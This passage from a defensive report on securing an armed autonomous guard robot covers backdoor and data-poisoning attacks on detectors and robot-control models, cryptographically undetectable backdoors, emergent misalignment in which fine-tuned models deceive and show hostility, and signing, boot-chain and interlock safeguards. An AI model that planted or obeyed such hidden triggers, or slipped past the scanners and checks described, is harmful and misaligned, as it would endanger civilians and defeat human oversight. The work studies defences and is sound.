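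The researchers doubt that the attack is practical. Anyone who looked through the data or ran a correctly labelled test could notice that a fifth or more of the labels were wrong. Success also varied with patch size in no clear pattern, so an attacker would need trial and error, and probably couldn't do that unseen. The researchers still consider a 52 per cent success rate a risk worth avoiding, and warn that subtler methods already work against simpler image classifiers. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) likewise found poisoned data alone an unreliable way to plant backdoors in object detectors. They had far more success when they assumed that the attacker controlled the training itself.

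MilCivVeh is limited as evidence about weapons. It is small and has no class for people. Its pictures come from public sources and mostly show vehicles from ground level, and the researchers added the patches digitally.

The low figure comes from Dahme's experiment, which used about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84 per cent of the recordings and trucks under 3 per cent. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5 per cent of the collection) as cars and trained a small network on the altered data. The network classified 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

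Most of the gap between 0.5 and 30 per cent comes from what each figure is a percentage of. The training set had only about 182 truck recordings, so 48 wrong labels affected roughly 26 per cent of them. The tasks also differ, because Dahme's network gives each sound one label, whereas a detector has to find each object in a picture before labelling it. Dahme's trucks were also ordinary ones, and adding a trigger to the poisoned recordings made no difference to the result, so the poisoning broke the truck class rather than planting a hidden backdoor. A separate score for trucks would have revealed the fault.

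The direction of the error probably matters too. Dahme pushed a rare class into a very common one, "car", which a network can guess when uncertain with little increase in its overall error. Making the hospital robot classify its 480 unarmed visitors as armed would push a common class into a rare one, which should take many more wrong labels. It would be easier to make the robot misclassify a small group of civilians, such as people with stretchers.

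Dahme's result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure, because it comes from one small network trained three times at each setting. The highest setting supposedly changed 192 truck labels, more than the training set contained. The unchanged overall accuracy is also odd. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, failing to recognise nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, so either the clean network was already bad at recognising trucks or accuracy improved on other classes. The experiment is still convincing evidence that a percentage of the whole dataset is a poor measure of safety.

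### Records, samples and suppliers

The earliest check is a record of where each picture came from, who labelled it and what has happened to it since. Dahme proposes protecting this record with hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. The developers hash each sample together with its label, then combine the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one is left. If somebody later alters a label, the final hash changes and the training program will not start. Checking any one sample in a collection of 9,600 takes about 14 hashes.

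Keeping a hashed record of the training data catches tampering between labelling and training. It misses false data added before the first hash, so a dishonest annotator's wrong label still gets a valid record. But if bad samples are found, the record shows which annotator or supplier delivered them, so the developers can remove everything else from that source. If a robot attacked civilians, the record would also help investigators tell whether its model had been poisoned or had learned the wrong goal without tampering.

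Next, inspectors have to check the samples. If 30 per cent of labels are wrong, an inspector who checks nine at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong label. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, the inspector has to check about 600 for the same chance. Inspectors also have to look in the right place. Dahme's false labels were all "car", so a review of the recordings labelled "truck" would have found none of them. Datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain mistakes, so a wrong label is weak evidence of tampering unless it is part of a pattern.

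Some poisoning attacks change the training images but leave their labels correct. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), these clean-label attacks can succeed with very small shares of poisoned data, and a person checking the labels finds no errors.

Software can search for such changes. The MilCivVeh team built AutoDetect, a tool that uses a network to compress and redraw photographs. The network redraws ordinary scenes well but unfamiliar patches badly, so the tool flags a picture when its worst-redrawn area stands out from the worst-redrawn areas of clean pictures. The researchers measured each tool by the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

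On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect scored 0.94. PAD, a method for locating patches, scored 0.90 there but 0.63 and 0.73 on two larger collections, where AutoDetect scored 0.97. PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, scored 0.54. Three more factory methods (CFA, EfficientAD and PatchCore) did no better than guessing on one public collection, so the researchers did not run them on the military pictures. They quoted published scores of 0.92 and 0.94 for TRACE, a rival method, on the public collections. AutoDetect's score varied with the size and look of the patch, and the method needs some pictures already known to be clean, 99 in this case.

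These scores alone don't show what share of a tool's alarms would be false, because that also depends on how rare poisoned pictures are. Suppose a tool catches 95 per cent of poisoned pictures, wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and searches 10,000 pictures of which 50 are poisoned. It will flag about 545 pictures, of which only about one in eleven will be poisoned. The tool is still useful, since a person can look through 545 pictures in a day or two.

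The next step is to control which outside datasets and pretrained models developers use, because few start from nothing. The MilCivVeh team, for example, used public pictures and pretrained detectors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for any single organisation to vet such material fully, and warn of datasets published under names that closely resemble trusted ones. A fixed list of approved sources prevents developers from using these lookalikes or downloading unapproved material to meet a deadline. It does not protect against an insider or an honest supplier whose own source was poisoned, and a clean model can still be swapped for another after delivery.

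### Scanning the finished model

An army that buys a model may never see the training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme for this situation, and work began in 2020. Research teams wrote software to detect trojans, the programme's word for backdoors, in finished models. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the software on models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

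Two approaches worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the network, without running it on any images. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison, but in large networks the traces become too faint. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would produce the attacker's output. It needs far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

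Inversion also gives the reviewer a recovered trigger to look at, though it may be hard to make out. In one competition, 100 people tried to identify what each recovered trigger showed, choosing from eight options. For one team's method, between 3 and 92 per cent chose correctly, depending on the trigger.

Scanners also find triggers that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat the grass as part of the cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a backdoor. TrojAI's scanners often raised false alarms over such "natural trojans". For an armed robot, these alarms are still useful. If the hospital robot's model mistakes stretcher poles for rifles, the developers have to correct it whether or not anyone intended the fault, though intent matters when they decide whether to distrust the supplier.

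The programme's scanners struggled most clearly with backdoors that work only some of the time. Four scanners scored perfectly on one set of language models whose triggers worked over 95 per cent of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller language models, the typical drop in performance was slight, so weak backdoors are not always harder to find. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works three times in ten and appears once in front of each of 200 robots that share a model, about 60 of them will respond.

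Scanners also tended to learn features specific to the test models they were trained on, and adapting one from pictures to text took a lot of work. Before trusting a scanner, an army would therefore want to check that it finds backdoors the army's own testers have planted in copies of the army's model. Using several scanners from different teams should help, since TrojAI's combined detectors outperformed those from any single team. The programme did not test models with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

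### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors will escape every efficient test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. So even if better scanners overcome the limits of TrojAI's, they could still miss some backdoors.

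"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can feed it inputs but cannot look inside. The trainer builds in a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the tester has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so more test pictures don't help, however cleverly the tester picks them.

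A tester who has the whole network and its training data is in a better position, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that even this may not be enough. In their attack, a dishonest trainer uses the correct data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers from which training starts. To detect this, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features and a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, so it does not show whether a similar attack would work on a detector like YOLO.

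Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset is weaker, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026) supports this view in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, arguing that if training on poisoned labels is enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument.

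Kaneko's argument is of little help in inspecting a robot before it enters service, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and usually has none. It is more useful after an incident, when recordings may show what the attacked civilians had in common. The argument covers only poisoning through labels.

The proofs give an army a strong reason not to leave training to a contractor it cannot supervise. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers supplied by the customer. Proving this takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method suits a customer who only rents computers, and is much harder to apply when the contractor also designs the training.

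Removing a backdoor doesn't always require finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without looking for germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of questions. Someone who wants x + y picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. An attacker who has spoiled one sum gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the correct sum almost every time.

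The trick works because addition has a regular structure, so the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and to one broader family of yes-or-no functions. Nobody has shown that deciding whether a person is armed belongs to any of these groups, and it seems unlikely that a picture of a man on crutches can be split into random pictures whose labels add up to the label of the original. The theory is promising but has no application to target identification yet.

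### Retraining from a trusted source

Training a new model from scratch removes a backdoor even if nobody has found it, provided the data and starting model are clean and the people doing the work are trustworthy. This is affordable for a small detector. Retraining fails if the developers reuse the poisoned pictures, which is another reason to keep good records.

Fine-tuning takes less computing than training a new model. Developers train the suspect model a little further on trusted pictures, hoping that the planted behaviour fades. This may weaken a crude backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoors can be built to survive it. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem, because TrojAI's methods reduced the threat but gave no assurance that the model was clean.

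Cleaning can also make the model less accurate at its ordinary task. If it raised the hospital robot's error rate from one unarmed person in a thousand to two, the software would flag about 175 more unarmed people a year as armed. An army that cleans a model on only a vague suspicion of a backdoor could therefore make the robot more dangerous. If the suspicion is serious, retraining from scratch seems better.

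### Robots run by general models

A vision-language-action model is a general model that steers a robot directly. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that users cannot audit the process that supplies these models. A backdoor in one can change the robot's actions.

*TMT* (2026) tested defences against three recently published attacks. BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task, GoBA makes it pursue a goal the attacker chose, and DropVLA makes it perform a single unwanted movement, such as opening its gripper. In all three, the robot performs normally unless the trigger is present. GoBA is the most worrying for an armed robot because each movement can look sensible while the sequence serves the wrong goal.

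The defence in *TMT* learns what the network's internal activity looks like during clean runs and raises an alarm when that activity changes. On tasks it had not seen before, it caught 100 per cent of runs with BadVLA's trigger and gave false alarms in 0.6 per cent of clean runs. The corresponding figures were 83 and 8.6 per cent for GoBA, and 74 and 0 per cent for DropVLA. If each of the hospital's 500 daily arrivals counted as a run, the 8.6 per cent rate would mean about 43 false alarms a day, and guards would soon ignore them. The comparison was also post hoc, so a fresh trial might produce lower detection rates.

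*TMT* also tried to clean the models by training them to respond to a picture with the trigger as they would to the same picture without it. With the trigger present, the retrained models completed their original tasks in 92 to 96 per cent of runs. This is encouraging, but the defender must already have the trigger. Fu and colleagues' method requires no retraining. It looks for a small area of the picture that disturbs the network's internal activity, and checks whether covering that area restores normal activity. It deals with visible triggers, so it offers little protection against one hidden in the wording of an instruction.

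General models have another weakness that needs no trigger. Betley and co-authors found that training a language model on one narrow task, writing insecure code, made it express hostility to humans, give malicious advice and deceive people in unrelated conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After training on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41 per cent, and adjusting its internal activity reduced the rate only to between 21 and 24 per cent.

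The effect also occurs in models that accept images as input. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small model on faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated photographs. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average rose from about 1 to 71 with pictures, but only to 41 with text alone. Checking a robot's model with only written questions would therefore underestimate the damage. The score still reached 39 when only 10 per cent of the training examples were harmful, but the paper gives the same figure for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a copying error. Further training on harmless examples reduced the problem but did not remove it.

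Such repairs can also hide the bad behaviour that remains. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data made models pass general tests, but they still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad data. The effect is similar to a backdoor triggered by the old training context.

None of these experiments involved a weapon. The attacks on vision-language-action models used robot arms, mostly in simulation, and the fine-tuning studies judged what models wrote, which may be a poor guide to how a robot moves. A detector with a fixed list of classes has no general way of treating people that bad training could corrupt, so the findings of Betley and co-authors hardly apply to the hospital robot as built so far. They matter more to an army that fine-tunes a general model on its own combat footage. A small batch of corrupted examples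 about one kind of encounter might then change how the robot treats civilians in other encounters, and testers who checked only the first kind would miss the change.

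## Keeping altered software and models off the robot

Suppose the hospital robot's developers have traced their training data, scanned the finished model and found nothing wrong. The model still has to get from the computer that produced it to a gun mount beside a road, packaged with the target table and everything else the robot reads. This package is the army's release 8. Anyone who can alter it on the way can make all the earlier checks useless.

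### Hashes and signatures

Each file starts on the build system, the group of computers that assembles code, models and settings into finished files. The build system computes a cryptographic hash of each file, the kind of fingerprint Dahme proposed for training samples. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and changing one entry in the target table changes about half of those digits. There are 2^256 possible strings, or about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

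A hash on its own catches accidents better than attackers, because somebody who can replace the table can often replace the recorded hash too. Code signing adds a mark that shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since. The army generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and puts the public one in every robot:

signature = Sign(private key, hash)

Verify(public key, hash, signature) = yes or no

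The robot hashes the files it receives and runs Verify. If anybody edited the table after the army signed it, the hash will differ and Verify will fail. An enemy who takes a captured robot apart finds only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Signing does not hide the files, so strangers could still read the class list, as investigators did with the Zaporizhzhia drone, unless the army also encrypts it.

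American rules now require much of this. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, as Harper (2026) explains in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.) Military organisations must build software in an automated process that protects it from tampering during creation and distribution. They must also record its origin and chain of custody in a form that others can verify cryptographically.

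### The table needs a signature too

The instruction's definition of covered software includes firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, but does not mention data tables. A contractor could sign the program, leave the target table in an ordinary settings file so that crews can edit it, and claim to have complied. An attacker could then change "never engage" to something else without a signing key. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) goes further by recommending integrity checks on information as well as software. An army would do best to name the table, thresholds, class names, no-strike list and zone map in the contract.

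If the army signs each file separately, an attacker can still combine signed files from different releases. A model usually outputs a class number, which the software looks up in a table of class names. Suppose release 7 has "person without a weapon" as class 1, "person with a weapon" as class 2 and "hospital staff" as class 3. Release 8 adds "person on a stretcher" as class 1, so the other numbers go up by one. A robot with the new model and the old table would treat unarmed people as armed and armed people as hospital staff, even though both files have genuine signatures. To prevent this, the army can list the hashes of all the files in one document, sign that document, and have the robot reject any set of files that doesn't match it completely.

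The cost is that changing one line means signing a whole new release. This is tolerable for a model that changes a few times a year, but a no-strike list may change daily. One compromise is to let the guard commander sign local settings that can only make the robot more cautious:

A = A(release) × A(local)

threshold = the higher of the two thresholds

A local 0 protects a class that the release allows the robot to engage, but a local 1 cannot remove the release's protection. Similarly, the robot may fire only where both zone maps permit it. Someone who steals the commander's key could stop the robot from defending the hospital, but could not make it engage civilians whom the release protects. These rules also prevent the commander from correcting a release that is too cautious.

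### Who may sign

The Pentagon's guide lists "dual authorization" among its controls for AI development, meaning that two people must approve a change. Suppose, for illustration, that each signer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of a key. If two must sign and their failures are independent, the risk that both are compromised is one in a million. But if each signer is available on 95 per cent of days, both are available on only 90 per cent. With three signers, any two of whom can approve a change, the army can sign on 99.3 per cent of days, and the risk that two are compromised is about three in a million. This seems better for an army that may have to correct a faulty table overnight.

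The two signers' failures may not be independent, however, because if both look at the same corrupted computer, they will approve the same false table. Each should compute the hash and read the changed rows on a separate machine. For ordinary program code, a second team can also rebuild the files from the same source and check that the hashes match. This is harder for a model, because training the same network twice often produces slightly different numbers unless the developers control every source of randomness. When the developers can't reproduce a model exactly, the signers have to rely on the records of its training run.

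The army can keep its private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that produce signatures but never release the key. An intruder who controls the attached computer may still get a false table signed, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere. The army also needs guarded backups in another place, because it could no longer update its robots if a fire destroyed the only modules.

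The robot's public key is not secret, but an attacker who replaced it could sign files that the robot would accept. Manufacturers can prevent this by burning the key's hash into memory that can be written only once. The army then cannot replace the key if the matching private key is stolen, so manufacturers usually burn in the hashes of several public keys at the factory. The spare private keys stay offline until the army needs them.

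### From the depot to the gate

The hospital robot has no network connection to the depot, so a technician brings release 8 on a USB stick. Because the robot checks the signature, the army does not have to trust the stick or the laptop that wrote it. But the program that reads the stick has to process the stick's contents before it can check any signature, so a flaw in that program could let malware in. The program should therefore be small and have no access to the rest of the robot.

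The robot copies release 8 into spare storage, verifies it, and keeps release 7 until the new version has started successfully. This takes twice the storage, but a power cut halfway through the update does no harm.

An attacker might instead install an old release. Suppose release 6 had a flaw that let anyone at the maintenance port edit the table in memory. Its signature would still be valid, so the attacker could reinstall it and use the flaw. To stop this, the robot keeps a hardware counter that can only go up, and rejects any release with a number below the counter. The robot should raise the counter only after the new release has run properly, or a faulty update could leave it with no working release it will accept.

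Owners sometimes have good reasons to return to older software, and the Pentagon's guide recommends both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. The army can do both by removing old releases from the robots and storing them at the depot. If release 8 misidentifies people, the army signs the contents of release 7 again as release 9. Until release 9 arrives, the robots must either stand unarmed or run the faulty version.

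If technicians visit each robot once a month, a correction takes 15 days on average to reach it. After a key theft, every robot they have not yet visited would still accept the thief's files. An expiry date on each release would at least stop robots from running old versions indefinitely, but a besieged hospital that no technician can reach might lose its robot when it needs it most. Expiry also requires a clock that an attacker cannot set back. It seems worthwhile at a gate with human guards, but much less so at a post without them.

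### Starting up

Secure boot repeats the checks each time the robot starts, and each program verifies the next before running it. The first is a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the processor. It verifies the boot loader, which loads the operating system. The boot loader verifies the operating system, which verifies the target identification program.

On many ordinary computers, the chain of checks stops at the operating system. A program opens the model and the target table later, as data, so the robot's developers have to extend the chain to cover them. Hashing a five-row table is quick. A general model with seven billion two-byte numbers takes up 14 gigabytes, so hashing it at 500 megabytes a second would take 28 seconds, an inconvenient delay if the robot restarts during an attack.

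A check can also fail in the middle of a mission. The guide recommends an automated response to integrity violations and a system that fails "in known state", but leaves the choice of response to the designers. The hospital robot could try a backup copy and, if that fails too, lock the gun but keep its cameras and loudspeaker running. An enemy could then disarm the robot by damaging a file. That is a real drawback, but human guards can cover the gate for an hour, whereas a shot can't be undone. An aircraft has to keep flying after such a failure, so its flight software must not depend on the weapon's files.

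Worn memory chips will cause some of these failures, and crews may come to treat every failure as routine, as the operators of one American weapon did with crashes.

The guard commander can't see from outside whether the checks passed, and malware could falsify a status light. Attestation solves this with a cryptographic report by which a device proves which software it is running. As the robot starts, each stage sends the hash of the next to a security chip, which combines it with the value it already holds:

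new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

The final value depends on every stage and on their order. The commander's terminal sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number and the final value with a private key that never leaves it. The terminal allows arming only if the value matches the one for release 8. Malware cannot replay an old report because it would contain the wrong random number. The terminal needs protection too, since an attacker who controls it can make it accept anything. A robot that keeps radio silence can attest only before it leaves and after it returns.

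The September instruction uses "attestations" for something else, namely signed records of how software was built and who handled it.

### What gets past these checks

| What the attacker does | Signature check | Version counter | Attestation at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the table on the USB stick | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reinstalls release 6 | Misses it | Stops it | Reveals it |
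| Poisons the training data before approval | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signs a false table with stolen keys | Misses it | Misses it if the number is high enough | Reveals it if the terminal has its own list of approved releases |
| Changes the table in memory after start-up | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A signature proves approval, not safety, so it does nothing about a backdoor that entered through the training data.

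Malware that enters through the camera software could alter the copy of the table in working memory without changing the stored file. The hospital robot may run for weeks without restarting, so the malware could remain for that long. Restarting every night would remove it, but the robot would be unavailable for a minute or so each time. The robot could also hash the table again before each request to fire, but malware that controls the operating system can falsify the result.

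This scheme doesn't work for models that keep learning in the field. Once a robot adjusts its own model, the file no longer matches the signed hash, and an inspector can't easily tell learning from tampering. The guide lists continued training after deployment as a threat, but leaves the organisation using the system to decide when learning should stop. If the hospital robot's model is frozen, the robot can't recognise a new type of ambulance until the next release, which seems a minor drawback.

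The guide includes integrity checks, dual authorisation and key management in its list of controls for developing AI, but omits them from its list for AI in use. The omission does not exempt anyone from these controls, because the guide calls its lists a starting point and weapons must also pass the department's general security process. However, a team that used only the second list might protect a model carefully in the laboratory and never check it on the robot. The procedure around the guide is also changing, because the Department of War (2025) announced a new approach to managing cybersecurity risk two months after the guide appeared.

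### Code that AI tools write

The September instruction also keeps developers accountable for changes that AI tools make to military software, and requires them to treat such code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. On any sensible reading, these functions include the target table and the code that applies the threshold.

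The approval's value depends on what the reviewer has to read. Suppose an AI tool rewrites 2,000 lines of code and reverses one comparison, so that the robot acts on scores below 0.90 and ignores those above. A tired reviewer could easily miss the change. The same reviewer would probably notice a changed row in a five-row table, which is a good reason to keep the firing rules in a small, separate program.

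Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this rule covers the AI tool that wrote the robot's code but not the model that recognises people at the gate. Its stated purpose is to trace "AI-driven components", which suggests it is meant to cover that model too. A separate rule clearly applies to the robot's model. It requires performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability, checked before deployment and monitored afterwards, but a model with a backdoor can meet them.

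MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, points out that the two documents are linked because developers may use only AI tools that meet the 2025 guide's security requirements for the department's proprietary software. This makes the otherwise optional guidance binding on those tools.

The instruction exempts research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use, and military organisations can request exceptions. It also strongly emphasises speed. Teams should test continuously rather than treat testing as a "final gate", delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, and reuse existing software by default. Requiring two people to sign every release creates a final gate, and reuse can spread one flaw to many weapons. An army can develop software quickly while slowly approving the few files that determine who may be shot, but someone has to insist on that slower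 approval, and the rules are too new to tell whether weapon programmes will.

### Walls inside the robot

Since start-up checks cannot stop malware that arrives later, designers also try to contain it. They divide the software into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over the camera program cannot access the memory that holds the target table. The compartments depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and communication between programs. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a single serious mistake in it can give an attacker access to every compartment.

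*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter design that DARPA tested in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The test vehicles included a research quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional testers broke into the helicopter's original software and gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked.

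Each aircraft had a flight computer, which read the sensors and controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. The researchers assumed that attackers might already control the camera, its drivers, the older mission software and all outside communications. Even then, only genuine commands from the ground station should reach the flight computer.

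The quadcopter ran its camera software and an insecure WiFi link inside a copy of Linux, which had a compartment of its own. A small separate component held the cryptographic keys, checked every command, and was the only route to the program that passed messages to the flight computer. The Linux compartment could send image data through this component to the ground station, but could not read the keys or send the flight computer orders of its own.

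The isolation between programs came from seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines. Under seL4, a program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. The capability also specifies what the program may do with the object. Many systems instead give a program all the rights of the user who runs it. According to the seL4 white paper, Linux and Windows cannot in this way limit each program to the rights it needs.

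Researchers have proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that seL4's code behaves as its specification requires. They also proved that a program can never modify data or gain rights unless the access policy allows it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) note in *The HACMS program* that the proof of correctness rules out several common kinds of flaw, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

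In February 2017 the rebuilt Little Bird flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article by Klein and colleagues, the attackers received root access (full administrator rights) and compromised some subsystems, but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, which is encouraging because few manufacturers employ specialists in mathematical proof.

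One flight against selected attacks cannot show how often such attacks would fail, and the proof has conditions. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on one family of processors. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) still listed three limitations: nobody had verified the kernel's start-up, the proof used a simplified model of the memory hardware, and it did not rule out leaks through the timing of operations. The compartments need secure boot because the proof does not apply to a robot that has loaded a different kernel. The quadcopter's designers also assumed sound cryptography and left out radio jamming. Klein and colleagues say their tools do not yet prove the security of a whole system.

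It is hard to tell how far these methods have spread to weapons in service. In 2018 Klein and colleagues reported that seL4 was in use in aerospace, autonomous aviation and internet-connected devices. *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (Andronick, 2019) described a growing number of applications around the world. Both accounts come from the kernel's developers, and neither is specific enough to show that any fielded armed robot uses seL4. The September instruction requires designers to divide software into modules and limit each one's rights, but does not require a mathematically verified kernel.

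The hospital robot could use the same design. One small compartment would hold the target table, the threshold and the place rule, and only that compartment could signal the firing circuit. The model would probably stay in a Linux compartment, because the graphics chips that run large networks depend on large drivers from their makers. Malware in that compartment could not edit the table or fire the gun directly.

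Malware in the Linux compartment could still misreport what the camera sees. The Little Bird can fly safely while ignoring its camera, so its designers could cut the camera off from the flight controls. But a robot that identifies targets needs its camera and model to influence the weapon, so its designers have to leave a channel open from the compartment to the table. If malware labels a patient "person with a weapon", the label reaches the table through that channel.

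## Stopping a false identification from firing the weapon

Suppose malware has labelled a man on crutches "person with a weapon", with a confidence of 0.97, and the label has passed through the only channel from the camera software to the target table. Any safeguard that keeps the gun from firing must now work without relying on that label.

Designers can add four conditions to table permission (A), confidence (C), the rules on place and time (R) and operator approval (H):

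fire = A × C × R × H × P × L × S × M

P is 1 while the gun has firing power, L is 1 while the gun stays within its hardware limits, S is 1 if a second classifier using another sensor also finds a weapon, and M is 1 unless a monitor forbids the shot. Once the robot is armed and a target is falsely labeled, H is the only one of the first four conditions that can still prevent a shot. H depends on the operator, who may be seeing the same false label. Adding P, L, S and M helps only if the malware cannot set them to 1 as well.

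### No firing power by default

On a powered mount, an electric actuator usually works the trigger. Designers can power the actuator through a relay that a spring holds open unless a current closes it. A cut wire, a flat battery or a crashed computer then leaves the gun unable to fire, whereas the same faults would leave a gun able to fire if it relied on a signal to block firing.

A computer can also freeze with its output stuck on. Engineers guard against the same fault in fuzes, the devices that set off the explosive in a shell or missile. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes rules that require certain electronic fuzes to have at least three breaks in the path of the firing energy. At least one must be dynamic, passing energy only while a circuit keeps switching it, so a stuck signal delivers no energy. Malware on the chip that does the switching could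 keep it going, so the rules' requirement for at least two separate logic devices matters more against malware than the dynamic break does.

### An interlock on its own hardware

The hospital robot's relay could sit on a small circuit board with its own processor, clock, power supply and sensors. The main computer would connect to the board by a single wire that carries only a request to fire. Since the wire can only be on or off, malware could not use it to send the board a new program. The manufacturer can store the board's program in read-only memory, so changing it would require replacing a chip.

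Accidents led fuze makers to adopt this kind of separation. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and that Second World War fuzes introduced a requirement for two independent conditions before arming. The American standard, MIL-STD-1316, now requires at least two independent safety features, each of which can prevent arming by itself and responds to a different physical condition. For example, a shell might need both the shock of firing and the spin from the barrel before it arms.

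Design guidelines in conference papers from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, define two features as independent if the failure "or subversion" of one does not affect the other. They do not count velocity and acceleration as different conditions. Under the guidelines, a fuze should preferably have its own sensors rather than share the missile's guidance sensors. Janow adds that if designers cannot isolate a safety feature from other software, that software becomes part of the fuze and must meet the same standard. By this reasoning, if the robot's interlock got the barrel's direction from the main computer, the main computer would be part of the interlock.

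Janow's rules also require "subverted safety testing", in which engineers deliberately defeat one feature and check that the other still works. An army could run this kind of test on an unloaded robot by writing a false label into the main computer and checking that the firing circuit stays open.

To estimate the chance of an accident, fuze engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of which failures must combine to cause it. If A and B must both fail, the probability is A × B. If either is enough, it is A + B − A × B. Redington reports that the Army's fuze review board has engineers enter software into the tree with a failure probability of about 100 per cent. That sounds harsh, but it saves them from having to analyse complicated code, provided simple hardware blocks the result. The standard allows one premature arming in a million before launch. With software at 1, two independent hardware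 features that each fail once in 1,000 would meet it:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is the right way to treat a model that may contain a backdoor no scanner can find. The standard's figures transfer less well, because they protect the weapon's own side. The previous edition, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, applies them until the shell is a safe distance away or friendly forces no longer need protection, so they don't cover whom the shell then hits. A fuze's task is also easier, because shock and spin reliably distinguish a fired shell from one in a warehouse, while no comparably simple measurement distinguishes an attacker from a patient. The interlock can establish that the gun should be live now and in this direction, but other safeguards have to identify the man on crutches.

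### Limits on time, direction, place and number of shots

Suppose the guard commander turns a key to arm the robot only when there is an alarm, and the interlock cuts the power after 15 minutes unless she turns it again. With 20 alarms a year, the gun is live for five hours. Unarmed people arrive at an average of 20 an hour, so about 100 of them a year would pass a live gun, compared with 480 × 365 = 175,200 if the robot were always armed. Few safeguards that cost as little as a switch reduce the danger as much. However, those five hours are riskier than most because people may be running towards the hospital. The gun would also be off if an attack came without warning.

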